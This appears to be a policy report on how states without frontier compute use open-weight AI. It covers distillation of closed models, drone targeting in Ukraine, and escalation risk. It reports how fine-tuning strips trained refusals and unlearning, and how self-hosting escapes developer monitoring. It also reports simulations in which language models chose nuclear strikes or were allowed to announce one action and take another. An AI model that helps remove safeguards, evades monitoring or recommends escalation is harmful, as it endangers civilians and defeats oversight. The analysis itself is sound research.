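The sum now runs over the tokens y of the teacher's written answer, and p(y) is the probability the student gave each token, given the question and the answer so far. This is ordinary fine-tuning on answers that another model wrote. Each answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities, which is one reason distilling a closed model takes very many questions.

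### Distillation campaigns against closed models

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that company's terms of service, and Anthropic also bars access from China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026 Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Jerusalem Post, under the same headline, reports that Alibaba generated over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Alibaba's campaign peaked at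 nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly reached the American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Moonshot and Z.ai make the Kimi and GLM models that did best among open-weight models in the UK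 and US hacking tests.

Both accusers have an interest in making these claims, since Anthropic competes with the companies and the US government wants to slow them down. Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 had been public since January 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The claim that large distillation campaigns took place is well supported, at least for Claude, because Anthropic can count the requests on its own servers. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from these campaigns. The advisory does not estimate how good Kimi K3 would have been without the Claude data.

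A third state can benefit from distillation once the company publishes the student's weights. Iran cannot buy access to Claude, but it can download Kimi K3 and get whatever ability Moonshot took from Claude, without sending any requests to an American server. It can then use Kimi K3 as the teacher for a smaller model, this time with full access to the output probabilities. An American company that detects and blocks a distillation campaign can therefore slow the spread of its model's abilities, but only until the next set of weights comes out.

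Anthropic argues that a model trained on another model's answers is unlikely to keep that model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that wants answers has no reason to collect refusals. But the teacher model's refusals also limit what the student can learn, which may be why Kimi K3 did poorly at the hardest hacking tasks. General skill at programming and long tasks passes to the student most easily, and it also matters for hacking.

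### Which safeguards survive

The developer of a closed model protects it with layers of safeguards, most of which are outside the model. The table shows what happens to each layer when a state runs a model on its own servers.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | On the state's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Check every exchange | Gone, unless the state installs its own |
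| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | Let the developer spot and stop misuse | Gone |
| Patches and withdrawal | Reach all users at once | Old copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Present, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| "Unlearning" of dangerous knowledge | Part of the model | Present, but fine-tuning can reverse it |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing from the model | Still missing, unless the state supplies it |

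Of the safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, monitoring by the developer is probably the most important for hostile states. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, which it links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The operators had automated much of their work with Claude, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and stop them. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen what they were doing.

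The loss of patches also affects careful users. After outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which users download over three million times a month.

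Trained refusals are easy to remove. Developers add them late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge, and this step changes what the model will do more than what it knows. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove such safeguards. A state may not need to do this itself. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

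Researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards through "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a dangerous area of knowledge and to resist relearning it. According to Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. That few examples could hardly teach a subject from scratch, so the training had probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

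Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models. A health ministry that trains a model on thousands of clinic notes, none of which contains a refusal, may end up with a model that answers questions it used to refuse. The ministry would probably not notice, because it would test the model on clinic notes.

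Bengio and colleagues report that models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A cyber agency that trains a model to attack other countries' networks could therefore get one that also behaves badly towards its own staff. Researchers have shown this effect in experiments, but how often it would occur in a government's own project is unknown.

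Gomes objects that none of this is unique to open weights. In 2024, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. This is a fair point against treating closed models as safe. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the customer's account. When a state fine-tunes downloaded weights, only the state can check the data and the model or stop the work.

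### Leaving the knowledge out

If late training only suppresses dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead keep the model from ever learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering dangerous documents out of the data used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the model's training compute, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

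Filtering has substantially reduced what models know about dangerous biology, but an attempt on gpt-oss had little effect, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering and badly on narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and both draw on ordinary programming.

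Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare comparison of the same model with and without filtering. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with further training. The company traced this to security material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

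Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the filtered version 81 percent. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the filtered version still did far better than Kimi K3, which Constantin reports solved 33.3 percent. Most of the improvement over Kimi K3 evidently came from general training.

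Moonshot also started filtering late, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the beginning of training. Moonshot AI states that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filter could not remove anything that Kimi K3 had already learned. The small effect in Moonshot's case is therefore weak evidence against filtering in general, though it does show that a developer gains little by filtering only the later stages. In any case, Moonshot had the modest goal of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted by Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

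Lack of compute would not stop a state from putting the missing knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* tested hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. By the same arithmetic as before, that would take about 40 hours on one H100 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and a state could use a hundred times as much compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to fine-tune because of its size. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 45 terabytes of memory, or forty H200 servers, but a handful of servers might be enough with LoRA.

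*Deep Ignorance* suggests that good training data may be the real bottleneck. A state with a cyber service can get such data for hacking fairly easily, because it has its own records and can use the large public literature on software flaws. A computer can also check automatically whether an attack on a test machine worked, so the service could train the model by rewarding successful attacks, without writing out every answer. A small state without such a service can more simply choose an unfiltered model. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's own test, more than the filtered Kimi. As long as one strong developer publishes an unfiltered model, filtering by the others makes little difference to anyone who can choose between them.

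Adapting a model is harder in biology, because much of the practical knowledge was never written down and no computer can check whether an experiment would work. A state with an old weapons programme has records, and staff who could judge the data. It could fine-tune the model on the records or supply them in the model's input through retrieval, which works no matter how carefully the developer filtered the training data. A state without such a programme would first have to find experts to assemble and check the material, and the lack of such experts is partly why it would want the model.

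## What have militaries built on open-weight models?

Militaries use open-weight models mainly in drones, where small models recognise objects in camera images and sometimes choose what to attack. They use large language models mostly for office work and intelligence analysis, and seldom disclose which model they started from. Russia is the best-documented case because nearly five years of full-scale war in Ukraine have left wreckage to examine and prompted much public discussion among the people who build Russia's weapons.

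### The Chinese army's Llama, and what licences allow

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters that Chinese researchers fine-tuned to answer military questions. They described it in a June 2024 paper, and Reuters drew wide attention to it that November. The researchers came from several institutions, including two under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They had only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If a record averaged 500 tokens, the training took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100. ChatBIT was a research project, and there is no public evidence that Chinese units ever used it. China now has much better models of its own.

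Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them in China. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended the permission to close allies, including France, Japan and South Korea in 2025.

Other developers set no such condition. Many Mistral and Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use, including military use. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model of December 2024 prohibited military use, but a month later the company released R1, which it had trained from V3, under the MIT licence, which allows it. Even a ministry that respects licences can therefore usually find a model it is allowed to use.

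### How CSIS studied Russia

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote the two most detailed accounts of Russia's military AI, both published in 2026. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* covers command software, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers drones.

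For both studies, Bondar's team followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed and semi-closed groups of engineers and volunteers who supply the army, and compared them with official documents and statements by Russian leaders. For the command study, they also read the General Staff's journals. For the drone study, they also interviewed Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts on the Russian armed forces.

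Each source has its own bias. Volunteers advertise their inventions, ministries advertise their progress, and the Ukrainian officers who describe Russia are at war with it. CSIS used no classified material, and Russia's ten-year armament programme is secret. The method is therefore good at finding tools that volunteers build and soldiers discuss, but it is likely to miss anything a state laboratory or intelligence service keeps secret.

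According to the drone study, Russia borrows models because it lacks computing capacity. Russia's national strategy aims to raise domestic AI computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030, for civilian and military use combined. An exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, the goal equals about 1,000 H100s, roughly what SK Telecom and its partners used to train A.X K1. In the 64-bit arithmetic used to rate supercomputers, it equals about 15,000. Even with 15,000 H100s, a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months.

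### Language models in Russian headquarters

According to the summaries of both studies, Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models for military use. The command study names Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and reports that they run on closed networks inside the organisations that use them. The drone study also names DeepSeek.

The detailed evidence is weaker than these summaries suggest. In its main text, CSIS's command study finds that the Russian armed forces had no certified text-analysis system in operational use, and predicts that they will "likely" draw on the models that civilian developers already use. Much of the support for this prediction comes from the Russian job market in 2025. Large companies worked with the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, while startups and research groups chose Mistral, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Saiga, a family of foreign models fine-tuned for Russian.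 None of the drone study's four case studies involves a language model. The studies thus give good reason to expect the Russian military to adopt these models, but little evidence that it had already done so.

According to the command study, Russian military authors rate language processing at only 1 to 3 on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, and image, radar and sound processing at 6 to 9. A 1 means that researchers have observed a basic principle, a 6 that a prototype works in realistic conditions, and a 9 that the system has proved itself in operation. These are self-assessments, but a military has little reason to understate its abilities in its own journals, so the low score for language is fairly credible.

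Russian commanders have a use for language models. They spend over 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, and a model can help with much of that. The supply of models has also grown. In the first half of 2026, Qwen processed 21.2 percent of the tokens on Yandex's AI platform for business customers, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's own models processed 54 percent.

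By November 2026 Russia's defence ministry was using a language model. Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people in 35 central command bodies had access to it, citing Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin. CSIS's finding that the military was still experimenting is therefore out of date, though 2,000 users are few in a force of more than a million. It isn't clear whether the system runs on foreign weights. In November 2025 President Putin insisted that defence rely exclusively on domestic AI, which gives officials a reason not to publicise the use of a foreign base model. A model can also have a Russian name and Russian training data but be built on foreign weights, as Saiga is.

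Closer to the front, Russia's defense ministry is introducing a command system called Svod. It combines satellite images, aerial reconnaissance, intelligence reports and open sources into one picture and uses AI to help officers choose a course of action, according to United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports that all six Russian force groupings have used its services. Both accounts rely on information from the ministry, so they show that Svod exists and has users, but not how well its AI works. According to CSIS, the ministry promoted an earlier system in similar terms, but that system's data links proved unreliable in the field.

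Glaz/Groza, the command software that has made the clearest difference so far, works without a language model. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. One program extracts the coordinates, and another calculates the firing data from stored artillery tables. CSIS estimates that this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

### Small vision models

The models in Russian drones are far smaller than language models. A typical one takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Target selection is then just ordinary code that discards boxes scoring below a chosen threshold and picks one of the rest whose class is on the target list. The code steers the drone to keep that box in the centre of the picture. At a threshold of 0.9, the drone will ignore many real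 targets, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 will make it attack more things that are not targets.

YOLOv5, a widely used open object-detection model, was released in 2020. Its standard versions have between about 2 million and 87 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 30,000 times the size of the largest. The "small" version needs about 16.5 billion operations per image, or half a trillion per second at 30 images a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computing module for robots that costs a few hundred dollars, can perform tens of trillions per second. Engineers can train the model to recognise new objects by fine-tuning the public weights on a few thousand labelled pictures, which takes hours on one graphics card. YOLOv5's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code, but a drone factory in wartime can ignore that requirement.

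Getting good pictures is harder, and Russia has organised this well. In 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of drone strikes that links each video to the operator's personal number, and the ministry uses the material to train models. A state research centre provides Platform-GNS, its software for building vision models, free to defence companies and universities. The manufacturer Kronshtadt sells Mushtra-E, which lets a unit retrain its recognition models on its own footage. Such tools let a military keep improving its drones even if frontier AI does not advance.

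### The V2U

The V2U is the Russian drone with the longest record of apparently choosing its own targets. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle an area before it attacks, with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, so jamming satellite signals doesn't stop it. American Tomahawk missiles used a form of this method in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out.

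The software on Russia's V2U strike drone reportedly includes a trained YOLOv5 network. Ukraine's military intelligence stated in June 2025 that the drone can search for and select targets on its own, and that it carries a Jetson Orin computer (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). At that time an operator could still take over through a Ukrainian mobile network, using a SIM card in the drone (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication.

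The drone most likely picks its own target, because it has a recognition network, which it wouldn't need if it only flew to stored coordinates. The lack of a modem means that it has no operator in flight, but doesn't by itself prove that it picks its target, since a cruise missile can also fly to stored coordinates without a link. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

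Some of the more dramatic claims about the V2U have less support. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But an operator may have been involved, because the versions without a modem appeared months later. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from photographs. It says the V2U identifies things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by class, which is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, since YOLOv5 assigns every object to a class.

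Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that it is unclear what the developers trained the drone to engage, which makes its usefulness hard to judge. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and generally a communication link. Later V2Us have made the point about communication outdated, but people must still retrain such models for new surroundings, as the paper also argued.

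### The Molniya and the strike of July 2026

The Molniya is cruder and far more common. Volunteers designed it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. The first version cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the established Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

According to CSIS, every mass-produced Molniya drone comes with basic machine vision. A human operator chooses a target, and the drone follows that patch of the image even if jamming cuts the link. It doesn't need to identify the object it is following. This kind of guidance is in everyday use.

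On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and Jetson Orins but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its contents, including terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack.

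An operator had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was reportedly trained to find propane tanks there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone determined targets on its own, but omits that the operator chose the location and the software only chose the target there. If a V2U did leave its route to attack a crowd, it had much more freedom than this drone.

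This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the V2U because the investigators read the target list rather than inferring it from the drone's behaviour, but it still comes from Ukrainian officials. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered modules show its product, but those modules came from other drones in the attacks, not the one that killed the three people. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Her own study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so either those people survived or she considers the V2U evidence weaker.

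In August 2026, Russian Deputy Defence Minister Yevkurov drew attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, in remarks that the state agency Sputnik published as *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). Ukraine describes the same development, though it has an interest in alarming its allies and Russia has an interest in impressing its enemies.

So far, nearly all documented combat uses of open-weight models involve small vision models, while militaries use language models in headquarters. The V2U and Molniya drones would work as they do now even if every developer stopped publishing large models.

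### What other states have done

Military AI is heavily advertised. Kronshtadt has promoted software for controlling drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that the software ever reached combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The table therefore separates what forces have fielded from what they have tested, bought or only announced. "Fielded" means only that forces use the system, not that it works well or contains an open-weight model.

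| State | What is documented | Kind of model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Target recognition, tracking and navigation; sound and text analysis | Vision, speech, language | Fielded |
| Ukraine | Drones that select targets, in Crimea | Vision | Tested |
| Israel | Commercial models on American cloud services | Language, speech | Fielded |
| Israel | Its own model for spoken Arabic | Language | In training when last reported |
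| Turkey | Kargu-2 attack drone in Libya | Vision | Fielded; autonomy disputed |
| France | Agreement with Mistral | Language | Bought |
| Iran | Drones and missiles with AI functions | Vision, navigation | Fielded; origin of the AI unclear |
| India | Tools that combine sensor data | Unclear | Fielded, by the army's account |
| South Korea | Meta's permission to use Llama for defence | Language | Announced |

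**Ukraine** is the closest comparison with Russia and is ahead in some respects. In early 2025, Russian military scholars put their own forces one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI improves particular steps but typically doesn't find, select and attack a target by itself, though it replaces 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. That makes Ukraine the best example of language technology in practical military use. *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's air force, the country also has automated gun turrets that use AI.

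Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for a national language model. The project began as a civilian one, and running the model on a military network would be a separate step. Militarnyi's *NeoLens Develops Offline AI Assistant for Android to Support Military Equipment Repairs* (2026) describes an app that helps military mechanics diagnose and repair equipment without an internet connection. Models that run locally on a phone usually have open weights, though NeoLens could have trained its own.

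**Israel** has used large language models in war more openly than most states, but the known cases involve closed models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after October 2023. A month later, the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that the signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, was training a model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Whether that model was built on an existing one, and if so which, is not public. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud and AI services because the unit had used them for surveillance of Palestinians. This gives other militaries another reason to prefer downloaded weights.

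**France** has the clearest link to a developer of open models. A framework agreement made public in January 2026 gives its armed forces and several defence agencies access to Mistral's models, which they can run on French infrastructure. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells others under closed terms, so the forces may not be using open-weight ones. Little is public about how they use the models.

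**Turkish**-made Kargu-2 drones may have selected targets autonomously in Libya in 2020, five years before the V2U became known. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator must approve every attack. Nobody has published code from the drones that could settle the matter.

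**Iran's** military AI is hard to separate from Russia's. According to the U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), Iran's Revolutionary Guards have integrated AI into drones, missiles and electronic warfare, and Iran's most visible contribution to Russia is the AI-enhanced Shahed drone. CSIS credits Russian engineers with adding computer vision to the Shahed and leaves open what part Iran played in the upgrades. The two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025, and in 2026 Iran reportedly used Russian-built Shaheds against the United Arab Emirates, so the improvements may now be reaching Iran. There is no good public evidence of an Iranian weapon built on a named open-weight model. The evidence for North Korea is weaker still, since the U.S. Army thinks Kim Jong Un's announcements of AI-enabled weapons are probably mostly propaganda.

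There is little public information about military use of open-weight models in **India** and **South Korea**. Indian officers have described AI tools that combined sensor data during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, but they did not name the underlying models. Russia has reportedly discussed producing the Lancet in India, but CSIS found no public business or academic agreement between the two countries that explicitly covers military AI. South Korea is unusual in having A.X K1 and other domestic models to choose from, so it may never need the permission Meta gave it.

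### What secrecy hides

Outsiders usually cannot tell which model a military system started from. A ministry that fine-tunes Qwen on a closed network has no duty to tell anyone. Russia's draft AI law, proposed by the government in March 2026, would regulate civilian developers but exempt defence and security entirely.

There are also no public figures on how often a V2U attacks something that isn't on its target list, what confidence score its programmers chose, or how many of these drones have flown. Nor are there public error figures for Svod's recommendations or the Ukrainian tests in Crimea. Without such figures, it is hard to judge how these systems would behave in a crisis, when a mistake could lead to a wider war.

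The evidence is also skewed towards vision models, because drones crash in enemy territory, where experts can open them and read their code. Experts can't recover a language model from a ministry's server this way. A military intelligence service could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few servers today for translation, targeting or cyber operations, and the CSIS studies' methods would probably miss it.

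## Could military use by these states start or worsen a catastrophe?

The main worry about military AI is escalation, in which each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one until a limited clash becomes a major war. The argument that states without frontier compute make this more likely has four premises:

1. These states field systems that they have hardly tested.
2. The systems misread events, or leave leaders less time to decide.
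3. Some of these states face nuclear-armed rivals.
4. The people in charge fail to stop the error.

All four premises have to hold in the same crisis. If two nuclear-armed states are already in a crisis, the third premise holds. If each of the other three independently has a one-in-two chance of holding, all four hold in one crisis in eight. If each has a one-in-ten chance, all four hold in one crisis in a thousand. Nobody has measured these chances, and they are probably not independent, because a commander in a hurry is also less likely to notice a mistake.

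### Testing and time

The first premise is well supported for drones but poorly supported for nuclear forces. Russia sends V2Us into combat without a link to an operator, and the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had failed to get around a building. In nuclear command, AI is probably used only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), which reports on the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. An error would therefore most likely begin in conventional forces and spread to nuclear ones.

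SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* describes how AI can shorten the time for decisions and how advice whose reasoning nobody can inspect can bias a leader towards acting. Autonomous weapons that hunt for missile launchers or submarines can also threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after an attack. A state that expects to lose that ability has a reason to use its nuclear weapons early.

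The best evidence on speed comes from the United States. In the first four days of the 2026 war on Iran, US forces struck 2,000 targets, which would have taken about six months in the campaign against Islamic State, according to South Asian Voices. AI can't explain all of this increase, which is about 45-fold, because the two campaigns differed in size and purpose. The time pressure falls mainly on the defender, since a government that may lose its radars and launchers within days has to decide sooner what to do with the ones it still has.

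There is much less evidence of misreading. There is no public record of commanders in these states acting because a military AI system mistook a harmless event for an attack, though a defence ministry would have strong reason to hide such a case.

### India and Pakistan, Korea, and Russia and NATO

**India and Pakistan** come closest to meeting all four premises. In May 2025 they fought for four days, and around 70 people died. They fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). South Asian Voices reports that India used AI tools to support its targeting. India has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan aims to deter threats at every level of conflict, as Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* explains. Pakistan might therefore consider using nuclear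 weapons if an Indian conventional attack were succeeding quickly.

*AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) argues that AI does not run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan, but that its use in conventional forces already shortens the time for decisions. People did stop the fighting between the two countries in May 2025, but with outside help, mainly American diplomacy, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). In March 2022, India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to admit it, and Pakistan did not fire back. The same accident during the May 2025 fighting would have been much harder to tell from an attack.

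On the **Korean peninsula**, the danger comes mostly from the two sides' plans. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for destroying the North's missiles before launch if an attack seems imminent. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Better AI for finding launchers makes the South's plan more credible, which gives the North more reason to fire first. There is little evidence that the North has fielded any serious military AI, but a South Korean system could still raise the risk, either by finding launchers accurately or by reporting launch preparations that aren't happening.

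**Russia and NATO** have more warning time and more practice at managing incidents. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some down. Poland asked its allies for consultations, and neither side escalated. There is no public evidence that the drones chose their own course, but an operator cannot recall a drone that has no radio link.

A more serious test came in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with cheap drones and damaged over 40 strategic bombers, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of mass destruction*. American officials put the number closer to 20. The attack was an example of the second-strike problem SIPRI describes, since a state with neither nuclear weapons nor frontier compute damaged part of a nuclear force. Russia's doctrine lists attacks that undermine its nuclear response among the grounds for nuclear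 use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

### What language models do in simulated crises

A government is much more likely to ask a language model for options than to let it give orders. But researchers have tested what models choose when playing a leader, because a model that chooses force in that role may also recommend it as an adviser.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It simulated eight invented nations, all played by the same model, over 14 days. Each day, every nation chose up to three actions, plus messages, from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The study ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

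All five models escalated at first, and they built up their forces in every scenario. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 percent of actions by the four models with safety training, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. Llama-2-Chat, the only open-weight model, launched nuclear attacks in 0.14 to 0.20 percent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, launched them in about 7 percent. It had not been trained to follow instructions either, so its rate is a poor estimate for a modern open model with its refusals removed. All five models are long out of date, but Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer ones in 2025, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

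Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Separately, asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result covers one model and ten runs per setting, and it also implies that a careless or aggressive prompt could increase escalation.

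Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game with three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played as two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

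Payne's rules explain some of this. The side that escalates further gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so a model that plays to win has a reason to escalate. An accident rule also sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more severe one, and the opponent is not told. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases the accident rule caused the final escalation.

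Two studies from August 2026 tested newer open-weight models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single final move in a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 launched in 83 to 100 percent of runs, as did GPT-5.2. Language affected some models' choices. When launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent did not test Hindi, Urdu, Korean or Russian, the languages that matter most for the three confrontations above.

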